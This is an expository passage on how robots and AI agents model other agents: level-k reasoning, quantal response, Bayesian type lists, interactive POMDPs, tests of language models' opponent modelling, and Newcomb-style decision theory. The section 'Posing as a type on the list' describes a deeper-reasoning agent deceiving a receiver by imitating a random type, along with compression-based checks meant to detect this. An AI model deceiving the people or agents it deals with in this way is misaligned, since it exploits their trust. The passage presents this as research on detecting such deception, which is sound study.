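Harsanyi's point is strongest in cases like the organ delivery. Suppose that robots of the same model yielded in 900 of 1,000 ordinary meetings. A modeller that looked only at this record would enter and clash, whereas one that considered what an organ delivery is worth would wait. But Kadane and Larkey can accept this, because they also tell the modeller to use evidence about what the other robot wants and how competently it pursues it. Harsanyi's complaint applies to an agent that only counts past choices, which they didn't recommend.

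It seems wrong to assume that the other agent is rational and infer an equilibrium from that when the agent is a machine that the modeller knows nothing about. Knowing that an agent is rational does little to help the modeller predict its choices unless the modeller also knows its payoffs. For example, a security robot whose job is to block a passage is perfectly rational to enter it every time. People can often guess one another's goals because they share so many of them, but a machine's goals are whatever its maker gave it or its training produced.

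The common prior is also hard to defend for such machines. Aumann argues that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But two robots from different makers have never had the same information, and each started with the probabilities that its designers or training happened to give it.

Kadane and Larkey's advice gives a modeller little guidance on where its probabilities should come from. Telling it to use the evidence doesn't help when it has hardly any, as with this morning's new robot. Assuming rationality at least gives the modeller hypotheses to work with, such as that the other robot will enter if waiting would be very bad for it. Harsanyi's more modest claim, that game theory helps an agent form expectations even about imperfect players, is therefore more defensible than his main one.

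Security analysts have developed adversarial risk analysis, which models how an intelligent opponent might reason but solves the problem for only one side, without looking for an equilibrium. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), an agent using this method in a simultaneous game with n players needs n − 1 probability distributions, one for each opponent, whereas game theory with incomplete information needs n(n − 1). For ten robots at a junction, that means 9 distributions instead of 90.

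### Level-k reasoning

Another comment on the exchange, *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, has a useful word in its title, "semirational", for competitors who are only partly rational. Level-k reasoning, which experimental economists developed in the 1990s, describes such agents by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 agent doesn't think about the others at all, and researchers often assume that it picks at random. A level-1 agent picks a best response to level 0, a level-2 agent picks a best response to level 1, and so on.

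| Modeller's level | What it expects of the other robot | q | Value of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks at random | 0.5 | 0 | Waits |
| 2 | Waits, as level 1 does | 1 | 10 | Enters |
| 3 | Enters, as level 2 does | 0 | −10 | Waits |

Unlike equilibrium, the model makes a definite prediction for each level and allows agents to hold wrong beliefs. For example, two level-2 robots will both enter and clash, because each believes the other reasons at a lower level. But the prediction is fragile, because the choice flips with every level. A modeller that misjudges the other robot's level by one will predict the wrong choice, unless the other robot is at level 0.

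The assumed level-0 behavior matters just as much. If level-0 robots always yield, level 1 enters, level 2 waits, and the whole sequence reverses. A random level 0 may be a reasonable model of a person who hasn't understood the game, but an unthinking delivery robot probably has a default, such as stopping for any obstacle.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), by Camerer, Ho and Chong, softens the flips by letting each agent expect a mixture of all the levels below its own. The number of steps that agents think ahead follows a Poisson distribution, so the average determines the share of agents at each level. With an average of 1.5 steps, a level 2 agent expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, which makes q 0.8, so it enters. A level 3 agent calculates a q of about 0.55 and waits. Across the population, about 59% of robots yield, almost the same share as in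 the third equilibrium, although none of these robots has correct beliefs about the others.

### Quantal response

Level-k agents above level 0 reason too little but never slip. Quantal response models drop the assumption that an agent always takes its best option, and assume only that it is more likely to take better ones. In the usual version, called logit, the probability of entering is

e^(λE) / (e^(λE) + e^(λW)),

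where E and W are the expected values of entering and waiting, and λ is the agent's precision. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always taking the better option. Small mistakes are common and costly ones are rare. With λ at 0.1, a robot that is certain the other will enter still enters itself 23% of the time, since entering is then 12 worse than waiting. If entering were 100 worse, it would do so about once in 22,000 meetings.

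In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent makes such mistakes and correctly allows for the other's. If each robot enters with probability p, entering is worth 10 − 20p and waiting is worth 2, so with λ at 0.1,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2p − 0.8)).

The solution is about 0.467, so q is about 0.533. Entering is worth 0.67, less than waiting, yet each robot enters almost half the time, and they clash in about 22% of meetings. A modeller that believed this about the other robot and made no mistakes itself would wait.

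Noise also reduces the number of equilibria. At this precision, 0.467 is the only solution, so the model gives a single value of q, whereas full rationality left three possibilities. Other equilibria reappear above a precision of about 0.2. At 0.3, for instance, there is an equilibrium in which one robot enters 89% of the time and the other 5%. The model is therefore less able to predict which robot will go first when the robots optimise more reliably.

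### How well the models predict

In Rosemarie Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Repeated elimination leads to 0, as it does in the quality game. But Nagel's players picked about 37 on average in the first round. If level 0 averages 50, then level 1 picks about 33 and level 2 about 22, so most people seem to reason for one or two steps. A perfectly rational player who picked 0 would have lost. Camerer, Ho and Chong likewise found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games.

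Fitting existing data is easier than predicting new behaviour. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (2014), Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden tested whether assumptions about level 0 carry over from one game to another, and their results didn't confirm the theory's predictions. Quantal response has a similar problem. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that it can match any behaviour in a single game if the researcher can choose any error distribution. Logit fixes the distribution, but λ must still be estimated from data.

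*Beyond Equilibrium* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2010) compared the main models on data from earlier experiments and found that a model combining levels of reasoning with quantal mistakes best predicted how people play a game for the first time.

All of these figures describe people, mostly in laboratories. A planner that searches many steps ahead isn't limited to one or two, and a robot that treats everything in its way as an obstacle takes none. An average of 1.5 steps is therefore a poor guess for an unknown machine, and so is a precision of 0.1. The modeller would have to estimate both from how similar machines have behaved.

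## Estimating the other agent's behaviour from what it does

If the two robots meet at the passage every day, the modeller can learn from what the other one does. The simplest way is to count how often it makes each choice. Albrecht and Stone trace this back to "fictitious play", a method from 1951 in which each player assumes that the other will choose each option as often as it has in the past. But a count is unreliable after only two or three meetings, and it leaves out anything the modeller already knows about how such robots work. The type-based method includes that knowledge from the start.

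### Updating a list of types

A type is one hypothesis about how the other agent behaves. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, describe how an agent such as a driverless car can use types to plan among others that it knows nothing about:

1. List the types that the other agent might be.
2. Give each type a starting probability.
3. After each action, multiply each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
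4. Choose the best response to the resulting mixture of types, and return to step 3 after the next action.

Suppose the modeller thinks the other robot always yields, always enters, or tosses a coin each time, and that these three possibilities are equally likely. As before, q is the probability that the other robot yields, and the modeller should enter if q is above 0.6.

| Seen so far | Always yields | Always enters | Tosses a coin | q | Value of entering |
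|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One yield | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.83 | 6.67 |
| Two yields | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.9 | 8 |

The modeller waits at the first meeting, because waiting is worth 2. The other robot yields, which rules out the possibility that it always enters. The yield also makes "always yields" twice as likely as "flips a coin", because a robot that flips a coin would yield only half the time. The modeller therefore enters at the second and third meetings.

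This assumes that the modeller sees the other robot's choice even when the modeller waits. Suppose instead that it sees the choice only if it enters, and that the robots will meet just twice. Waiting both times brings a total of 4. Entering at the first meeting is worth 0 on average, but half the time the other robot yields, and entering again is then worth 6.67. If the other robot doesn't yield, the modeller waits at the second meeting and gets 2. Entering first therefore brings an average total of 4.33, so the modeller should do that, partly to learn how the other robot behaves.

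To work this out, a planner has to consider how its own beliefs will change. Zhu and Lin treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Here the hidden part of the state is the other agent's type. Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny problems. A planner can use less computation by assuming that its current beliefs will never change, making the best plan on that basis, and planning again after each move. At the passage, that planner would wait both times and learn nothing.

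### A robot that is not on the list

Now suppose the other robot yields twice, enters the third time, and then repeats the pattern. After the two yields q is 0.9, so the modeller enters at the third meeting and clashes. "Always yields" now has probability 0, as "always enters" already did. The modeller is therefore certain that the robot tosses a coin, and no later observation can change this, because 0 multiplied by anything is 0. Since q stays at 0.5, the modeller waits at every later meeting and gets 2 each time.

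If the robot knew the pattern, it could enter twice in every three meetings and average 7.33. Even fictitious play, which only counts past choices, would do better than the list. After the first meeting, the share of yields never falls below two-thirds, so a robot using fictitious play would keep entering and average 3.33.

Letting the types make mistakes delays the wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it. If the first two types make mistakes 5% of the time, q falls only to 0.61 after the clash, which is just high enough for the modeller to enter again. But a coin flip still fits the record better than a robot that yields 95% of the time, and q has fallen to 0.55 by the end of the second round of the pattern.

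Adding the true pattern to the list works much better, even if its starting probability is very small, as long as it isn't zero. If it starts at 1% and the three original types share the rest equally, its probability rises to 66% after six meetings and 94% after nine.

The difficulty is knowing what to add. Zhu and Lin assume that every type responds only to the current situation, which they admit is a strong assumption. It excludes a robot that counts its meetings and one that is learning about the modeller while the modeller learns about it.

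### The grain of truth

An agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some positive probability to how the others really behave. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 result that Bayesian agents with a grain of truth, playing the same known game repeatedly, converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. The equilibrium need not be a good one. Two learning robots could settle on the other one always going first, which gives the modeller only 2 per meeting.

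The condition is hard to meet when every agent is learning because, as with Alice and Bob, the best response to a list of strategies may not be on the list. Leike and colleagues give an example in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the best response is on the list. Their list contains grim trigger and, for each round t, a strategy that cooperates until round t or until the other agent defects, then always defects. A Bayesian agent with this list cooperates until it thinks the other will soon defect, then always defects. This behaviour is on the list, so two such agents have a grain of truth, and they either cooperate forever or both end up defecting.

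Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. If this one strategy is added to the list, the best response to the list is no longer on it. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models, and here each agent is part of the other's environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites several proofs, by Nachbar and by Foster and Young, that a list with a grain of truth can't have certain combinations of properties.

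Leike and colleagues found a large list that does work, using a theoretical device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions such as "Is this program more likely to enter than to yield?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. For example, a robot could ask this question about itself and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, half the time each way. The robot then enters half the time, and neither answer contradicts what it does. With such an oracle, the list can include every strategy a computer could carry out, along with the best responses to beliefs about the list.

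If the agents don't know the game either, a grain of truth isn't enough to guarantee that they converge to an equilibrium. Because a single mistake may do permanent damage, a Bayesian agent may avoid experimenting and never learn that an option was safe. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. They prove that if all the agents do this, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

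*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2016 paper hadn't fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian agents, not ones that use Thompson sampling. The new paper proves that Bayesian agents with beliefs about the large list do converge in known repeated games. They can even reach equilibria in which agents randomise, although nothing requires a Bayesian agent to randomise.

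This answers in theory whether such beliefs can exist, but it is less useful to the robots at the passage. The strategies are "limit-computable", which means that a program can approximate them ever more closely but can't compute how close it is. The agents also need to use the same oracle, because its random answers make their beliefs about one another consistent. Two makers who could agree on an oracle could more easily agree on which robot goes first.

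### Modelling an agent that models you

A modeller can also allow for a learning opponent by representing that opponent's beliefs. The interactive POMDP (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) is a framework for doing this, and *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. An agent in an ordinary POMDP has beliefs about the state of its surroundings. An interactive POMDP adds beliefs about the other agent's type, which now includes that agent's goals and beliefs. Those beliefs may be about the modeller, and so on down to a fixed depth, where an agent reacts to events without modelling anyone. The hierarchy resembles level-k reasoning, except that the agents also update their beliefs as they go.

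Suppose the other robot is a learner that uses the three-type list, and the modeller knows this. The other robot starts out thinking that the modeller is as likely to yield as to enter, so it will wait at the first meeting. The modeller can therefore enter and collect 10. The other robot then rules out the type that always yields. Of the two remaining types, one never yields and the other yields half the time, so the other robot will never again put the chance of the modeller yielding above 50%. It waits at every later meeting, and the modeller gets 10 each time. But if both robots reason as the modeller does, both enter at the first meeting and clash.

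The amount of computation grows quickly with depth. If the modeller considers three types of robot, and each of these considers three types of modeller, there are nine combinations. At a depth of five there are 243. The modeller has to update the beliefs in each combination after every meeting, and solve a planning problem to work out what an agent with those beliefs would do. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests language models against simulated opponents of this kind. Describing the state of an opponent that learns only the other player's habits takes 2 numbers. Describing one that models such a learner takes 13, and one a level deeper takes 37.

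Even with more computing power, an agent of any finite depth can't represent a deeper one, because it would have to contain a complete model of itself, as would each of two agents with perfect models of each other. A reflective oracle avoids this circularity in theory, but an agent with a fixed depth can't.

### Posing as a type on the list

Alon and colleagues show how an agent that reasons more deeply can take advantage of this. In each of the 12 rounds of their main game, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers some of it to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender is one of three types. Two are self-interested, and they start with offers close to zero and raise them after a refusal. The third makes offers at random. The receiver can earn more from a self-interested sender by refusing low offers for a while, but refusing doesn't change a random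 sender's offers, so the receiver accepts any offer if it believes the sender is random.

A sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the receiver and foresee all this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the sender is random, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the low offers never give the receiver a strong reason to change its mind. On average the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's goals. Like the coin on the modeller's list at the passage, the random type ensures that something on the list can account for any behaviour, but it can also lead the receiver to mistake deliberate behaviour for random behaviour.

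Their remedy doesn't require the receiver to understand the deception. The receiver runs two checks on each type:

- Is the behaviour typical? The receiver simulates 200 sequences of actions by that type and compresses them with the file-compression program gzip. If the real sequence compresses unusually well or badly by comparison, that type probably didn't produce it.
- Is the payoff typical? The receiver checks whether its total earnings are within the range that it would expect against that type.

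The receiver rules out any type that fails either check for the rest of the game. If no types are left, it concludes that its opponent is not on the list and stops using its beliefs. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it then guards against the worst case. In the money game, it refuses every further offer. This hurts both sides, so a sender that knows about the rule has a reason to act so that at least one type keeps passing both checks.

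The threat partly worked. Deceivers still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and make some generous ones. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Without the checks, a deceived receiver earned about 0.1 per round. The best settings roughly doubled that against the less demanding deceiver, but most settings lowered it against the more demanding one because the alarm ended the dealings early.

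False alarms are a serious weakness of these checks. When the sender really was random, the strictest settings almost always triggered an alarm before the game ended. Even with the loosest settings, the receiver's average fell from 0.5 to about 0.4. The checks also can't distinguish a deceiver from an honest agent that the receiver has modelled badly, and an opponent that is more generous than expected can trigger them.

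At the passage, a check on behaviour would eventually detect the robot that yields twice and then enters. After 30 meetings it has yielded 20 times, and a fair coin would produce at least that many yields only about 5% of the time. The check on payoffs would not detect it, because a modeller that always waits gets exactly the 2 it expects. Punishing the other robot also makes less sense here than in the money game. The modeller would have to enter every time and accept −10 whenever the other robot entered too, so a modeller that no longer trusts its list should probably wait.

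### What networks learn about their partners

In all these methods, a designer decides what the agent should represent about others. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether a neural network would learn to represent its partners without being designed to. They trained networks with memory to play a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players make and serve soup together. The only goal was to deliver more soup. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve, and the network could tell its partner which of these jobs to do.

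To see what the network had learned, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read a partner's speeds from the network's internal activity. They used 46 partners, five kitchens and 20 runs for each combination. At the start of a game, the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the game went on. The network also tended to give its partner the job the partner was faster at. When the researchers swapped the partner for one with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, soup production dropped and then recovered.

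Another network met the same range of partners but couldn't assign their jobs. Its activity contained much less information about the partners' speeds, even less than the activity of a network that had trained with only one partner but could direct it. Meeting varied partners was apparently not enough; the networks came to represent their partners' speeds well when they could use that information.

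Networks that could see only their own square and what they were carrying also learned to adapt. In a variant with partners of different competence, they delivered 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a network trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

These results come from one cooperative game, and knowing how fast a partner works is much simpler than knowing what it believes. Still, the results suggest that makers should be careful about how they train robots. A robot trained in a simulator where its actions never influenced other robots might not learn to represent them, and could then do badly at a real passage, where its actions today affect what the others do tomorrow.

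### Good play without a good model

Success against an opponent is weak evidence that an agent has modelled it correctly. Xie and colleagues tested this with language models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. The hider and the seeker each pick one of two places. If the picks match, the seeker wins a point and the hider loses one. If they differ, the hider wins a point and the seeker loses one. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers knew the exact probability of each opponent's next move and what that opponent expected the language model to do. They could therefore measure separately how well the model played, predicted the opponent's moves, and reported the opponent's beliefs.

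Training on examples of good moves improved the play of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Against the deepest opponent used in training, its average score as seeker over 50 rounds was −13.5 before this training and +2.3 after it. As hider it still lost points on average, but only 1.2 instead of 14.4. A version that had also learned to write out its reasoning about the opponent played better in both roles too. But when the researchers asked that version for the probability of the opponent's next move, its average squared error was 0.131, whereas always answering 50% would have given 0.052. Its reports of what the opponent believed were also less accurate than a constant guess.

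This can happen because in hide-and-seek, as at the passage, a forecast only has to be on the right side of a threshold, which in hide-and-seek is 50%. But the threshold can move when the payoffs change. At the passage, a modeller that believes q is 0.9 when it is really 0.7 makes the right choice at the usual payoffs. If the penalty for a clash is 50 instead of 10, the threshold rises to about 0.87, and the same mistake makes the modeller choose wrongly.

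Qwen was also trained to forecast probabilities directly. Its error was 0.012 when the input stated what kind of opponent it faced, but 0.052 when it had to infer this from past moves. Training on cases with and without this information cut the second error by about a third. Forecasts improved for the two deeper kinds of opponent but got worse for the simplest kind.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was also better at using information than at finding it. Over 54 decisions, the share in which it chose the best move rose from 66.7% to 96.3% when it was given the opponent's actual beliefs. In a separate test, its own estimates of those beliefs had about twice the error of a constant guess. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and newer ones may be better at this. Asking a model for an explicit prediction before each move doesn't reliably help. It raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points per match,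 with no clear gain as seeker. It lowered the larger Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones.

### When prediction beats caution

At the passage, the cautious default is to wait and receive 2. Forecasting can improve on this only if the other robot yields more than 60% of the time when the modeller expects it to. Designers of early chess programs faced a similar choice. Albrecht and Stone recount that most of these programs planned against a perfect opponent, but researchers found that a program could do better by exploiting the weaknesses of real opponents.

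Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, measured how much prediction helps in a game where two agents race to collect food on a small grid and can see only nearby squares. They compared two learning agents that were identical except that one received a map of where its opponent was probably heading. A separate network inferred this map from what the agent had seen of the opponent. On a grid with seven scattered pieces of food, an even share is 3.5. In the settings where both agents trained well, the agent with the map collected 0.64 more pieces per game than the agent without it against a familiar opponent when they could see 2 squares, and 0.41 more when they could see 5. Against another food-seeking opponent that the agent hadn't trained against, the gains were 0.31 and 0.52 respectively.

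The advantage nearly disappeared in two situations. On a map with plenty of food close together, losing one piece mattered little because another was nearby. Against an opponent that tracked the learner and tried to deny it food, the advantage was only 0.12 or 0.02 pieces, well within the variation between training runs. Petran and Edelkamp explain that such an opponent's goal is the learner itself, and the learner already knows its own destination. They ran each setting only three times, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

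Their agent also came to depend on its predictions. When they blanked out the map after training, its score with the shorter range of vision fell from 3.33 to 2.23, about half a piece below the agent trained without a map. Part of this drop may be due to the unfamiliar blank input. But in settings where the ordinary agent trained badly, the agent with the map kept much of its lead even when the map was blanked out. Some of the benefit of modelling an opponent may therefore come from more stable training rather than from better predictions during play.

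Cautious planners can also be surprisingly hard to beat. Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners on a task in which up to 50 agents have to find routes through a shared space, against opponents that included rational and malicious agents. A simple class of planners that they call "safe agents" did well in most cases and needed much less computation than more elaborate methods. In traffic, an agent can often avoid a collision by waiting briefly, so predicting what others will do rarely saves it much more than a short wait.

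A modeller can combine the two approaches by limiting how much it can lose by acting on its predictions. Entering earns 8 more than waiting if the other robot yields, and 12 less if it doesn't. If the modeller enters only when its forecast favours entering and one more clash would leave its total no more than 24 below what constant waiting would have earned, its total can never fall more than 24 behind, however well a rival anticipates its forecasts. A modeller that counts and keeps entering against the robot that yields twice and then enters gains 4 over waiting in every three meetings, so the limit never stops it. But the limit does not protect the modeller against a rival that enters at the first meeting to teach it to wait, because waiting is the modeller's fallback.

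## When the other agent's choice depends on one's own

Worst-case rules, equilibrium reasoning and learning from past behaviour all assume that the other robot would do the same thing whether the modeller enters or waits. A learning agent may consider how its choice today will affect the other robot tomorrow, but not how their choices today are connected. In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) calls this assumption "independent free choice" and places it at the core of classical game theory.

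The assumption can fail if the other robot sees or predicts what the modeller is about to do. It can also fail if the two robots run the same or similar software and so tend to choose alike, or if each can read the other's program before acting.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a likely copy

Suppose two agents play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, except that a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. The modeller believes that whichever option it takes, the other agent will take the same one with probability s. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software, unlike people, can easily end up in this position, for instance when different people use copies of the same program to act for them.

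| | Other agent chooses the same | Other agent chooses differently | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modeller cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3s |
| **Modeller defects** | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4s |

Cooperating is better when 3s > 5 − 4s, or when s exceeds 5/7 (about 0.71). At s = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent values each option by what it would expect given that it took that option.

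Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. The other agent runs its program elsewhere, and the modeller's choice can't affect it. As in the standard analysis, defecting is then better whatever the other agent does, by 2 if it cooperates and by 1 if it defects, so the modeller should defect at any value of s, even 1. A causal theorist can agree that cooperating would be good news about the other agent, but won't count that as a reason to cooperate. Similarly, leaving an umbrella at home may be evidence of a dry day, but it doesn't keep the rain off.

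Evidential theorists reply that two copies that reason causally get 1 each, while two that reason evidentially get 3 each. Causal theorists answer that the first pair were unlucky in their opponents, since either of them would have done even worse by cooperating. The dispute has remained unresolved since the philosopher Robert Nozick drew attention to it in 1969. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, the philosophical literature also offers little help to anyone who wants to build either kind of agent. Some common learning methods produce roughly causal behaviour and others roughly evidential behaviour, so a developer may build one kind without having chosen it.

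### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for the two theories. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In Fourny's version, the predictor has been right in all 1,000 of its previous games.

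If the predictor is right with probability s, an evidential reasoner expects $1,000,000s from taking only the opaque box and $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − s) from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box if s exceeds 0.5005. A causal reasoner takes both because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and in either case the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

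David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same, and that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. For each prisoner, the other's cooperation corresponds to the million, defecting corresponds to taking the extra thousand, and a copy's choice takes the place of the prediction. The required s is higher in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the gain from defecting is large compared with what the other agent's cooperation is worth. The evidence usually differs too, since the agent with the boxes knows of 1,000 correct predictions, while a prisoner may know almost nothing about how the other thinks. Lewis's comparison doesn't give an agent a value of s, but it helps the agent reason once it has one.

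Fourny thinks both answers to Newcomb's problem are rational but rest on different assumptions about what the prediction would have been if the agent had chosen differently. People who take both boxes assume that if they had taken one, the prediction would have been the same, and therefore wrong. People who take one box assume that if they had taken both, the prediction would still have been right. Fourny calls the second view "contingent free choice", because the agent could have acted differently, but the prediction would then have been different too. This doesn't require the choice to change the past, since a common cause can link two events when neither affects the other.

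An engineer could often find out whether a robot whose program made a different choice would have received a different prediction. It would have if the predictor ran a copy of the program, but not if the predictor went by the robot's brand. Causal theorists will object that when the robot chooses, its program is as fixed as the contents of the box. So the engineer can establish how the choice and the prediction are linked, but not whether the link is a reason to take one box.

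### Knowing one's own choice

In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, Gilboa (1993) reconsiders the argument that rational and identical players should cooperate. He argues that it draws on a formal model in which players know their own choices, and that this model may be inconsistent whether or not the players should cooperate.

Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a model that lists possible states of the world and specifies what every player does in each. In every state, each player knows its own action. If the players also know that they are identical, only two states remain, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. In the first, the modelling agent knows that it cooperates, so it knows that the other agent does too. To check whether cooperating is rational, it must ask what it would get by defecting. If the other agent would still cooperate, defecting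 would yield 5, and cooperating was a mistake. If the other agent would defect too, defecting would yield 1, and cooperating was right. The model does not specify which of these the other agent would do.

Gilboa prefers models in which an agent has no beliefs about a choice while making it, much as Levi and Spohn recommend. The calculation with s meets this condition because it uses the probability of the other agent's choice given each of the modeller's options, and assigns no probability to the options themselves. A modeller can therefore use s for its copy even if it may not assign the copy a plain q, which would amount to predicting itself. Gilboa's diagnosis clears up a confusion in the models but does not settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists.

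### "If I cooperate, so will the other"

Bonanno examines a player who believes that the other player will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. On a basic definition, a choice is rational if it is the best one given the player's preferences and beliefs. It is therefore rational for this player to cooperate, and anyone who disagrees has to find fault with her belief.

Critics usually appeal to an independence condition, which requires a player's beliefs about the other's choice to stay the same whichever option she supposes she takes. They argue that the players choose without knowing each other's choices, so changing one choice can't change the other. Bonanno traces this condition through several definitions of rationality in game theory, where it is often unstated.

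Rationality may not require an agent to treat another's choice as independent of its own. Two choices can be correlated because they have a common cause, and game theorists already accept this when they discuss other people. Aumann gives the example of a player who thinks that two opponents will act alike because they went to the same business school, although neither influences the other. It would be odd to allow this belief about two opponents but forbid it about oneself and one opponent. Spohn bases a solution concept, the "dependency equilibrium", on this idea, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such equilibrium.

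A causal theorist can accept the common cause and still insist that only effects matter to a decision. Bonanno's defence therefore shows only that the belief can be coherent, not that an agent should act on it. His basic definition of rationality is also very permissive. He says it counts as rational the people who sold their homes because a radio preacher had told them the world would end in May 2011. A robot's maker will also want to know whether the belief is true. Bonanno mentions a player who doesn't know that her opponent is a computer programmed to mirror her choice. She may rationally defect if she believes her opponent will defect whatever she does, but on his payoffs she will then get 1 instead of the 2 she would have got by cooperating.

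### Players who can partly see each other

If the other agent can detect what the modeller is planning, the modeller's choice affects the other agent's choice, and a causal theorist can take that effect into account. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, contrast ordinary "opaque" players with "translucent" ones. A translucent player may believe that the other players would change their strategies if it changed its own.

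In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and provoke the other firm to sue as well. Suing then gains r but costs εp on average, so neither firm sues if εp is greater than r. If the penalty is 20 times the reward, a leak probability just above 5% is enough to deter both firms.

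*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) applies the idea to an agent that intends to cooperate. The agent believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, but would notice a switch to defection with probability α and then defect too. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the agent should cooperate exactly when αβb > c. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3β and defecting is worth 1 + 4(1 − α)β. If β is 0.9, cooperating is better only when α is above about 0.53. If β is 1/3 or less, cooperating is no better than defecting, even if the other is certain to notice the switch.

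This depends on how the other agent would respond. An agent that simply takes its best response will defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever it sees, so the modeller has no reason to cooperate just because that agent can see its choice. At the passage, a robot that sees that the modeller will enter does best to yield. Suppose the other robot sees what the modeller intends with probability α and picks its best response, and otherwise yields half the time. Entering is then worth 10α, so the modeller should enter if α is above 0.2. But if the other robot is probably a copy of the modeller, entering becomes less attractive, because the copy will probably enter too. The modeller therefore needs to know why the two choices are linked, not just that they are.

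Halpern and Pass also consider players who are all rational and believe that the others would remain so even if they themselves switched options. If nothing restricts the players' beliefs about how the others would react, repeated elimination removes an option only when another option's worst payoff is better than its best. The robot carrying an organ must still enter, because −10 is better than −20. But in Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game, where ordinary reasoning leaves only a quality of 0, all eight options now survive. Translucency therefore allows cooperation but doesn't make it likely, and the modeller can't predict much until it knows something about how the other agent would react.

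### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, observes that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his model, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The programs then read each other and act. One of them can be very short:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
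```

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is an equilibrium in the players' game, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Causal and evidential theorists can agree on it, because a player's choice of program causes what the other program does. But the makers are now the ones choosing, and the theory doesn't explain how a robot should reason once it is deployed.

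The copies also need a way to behave differently at the passage, so their program would have to include a rule such as letting the northbound robot go first when two copies meet.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because one extra space in the other file makes it defect. Two makers with different hardware could hardly submit identical files even if they wanted to cooperate. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a sturdier program. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and both cooperate. Without the 1% chance, the chain would never end. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of only about 1.04 against this program.

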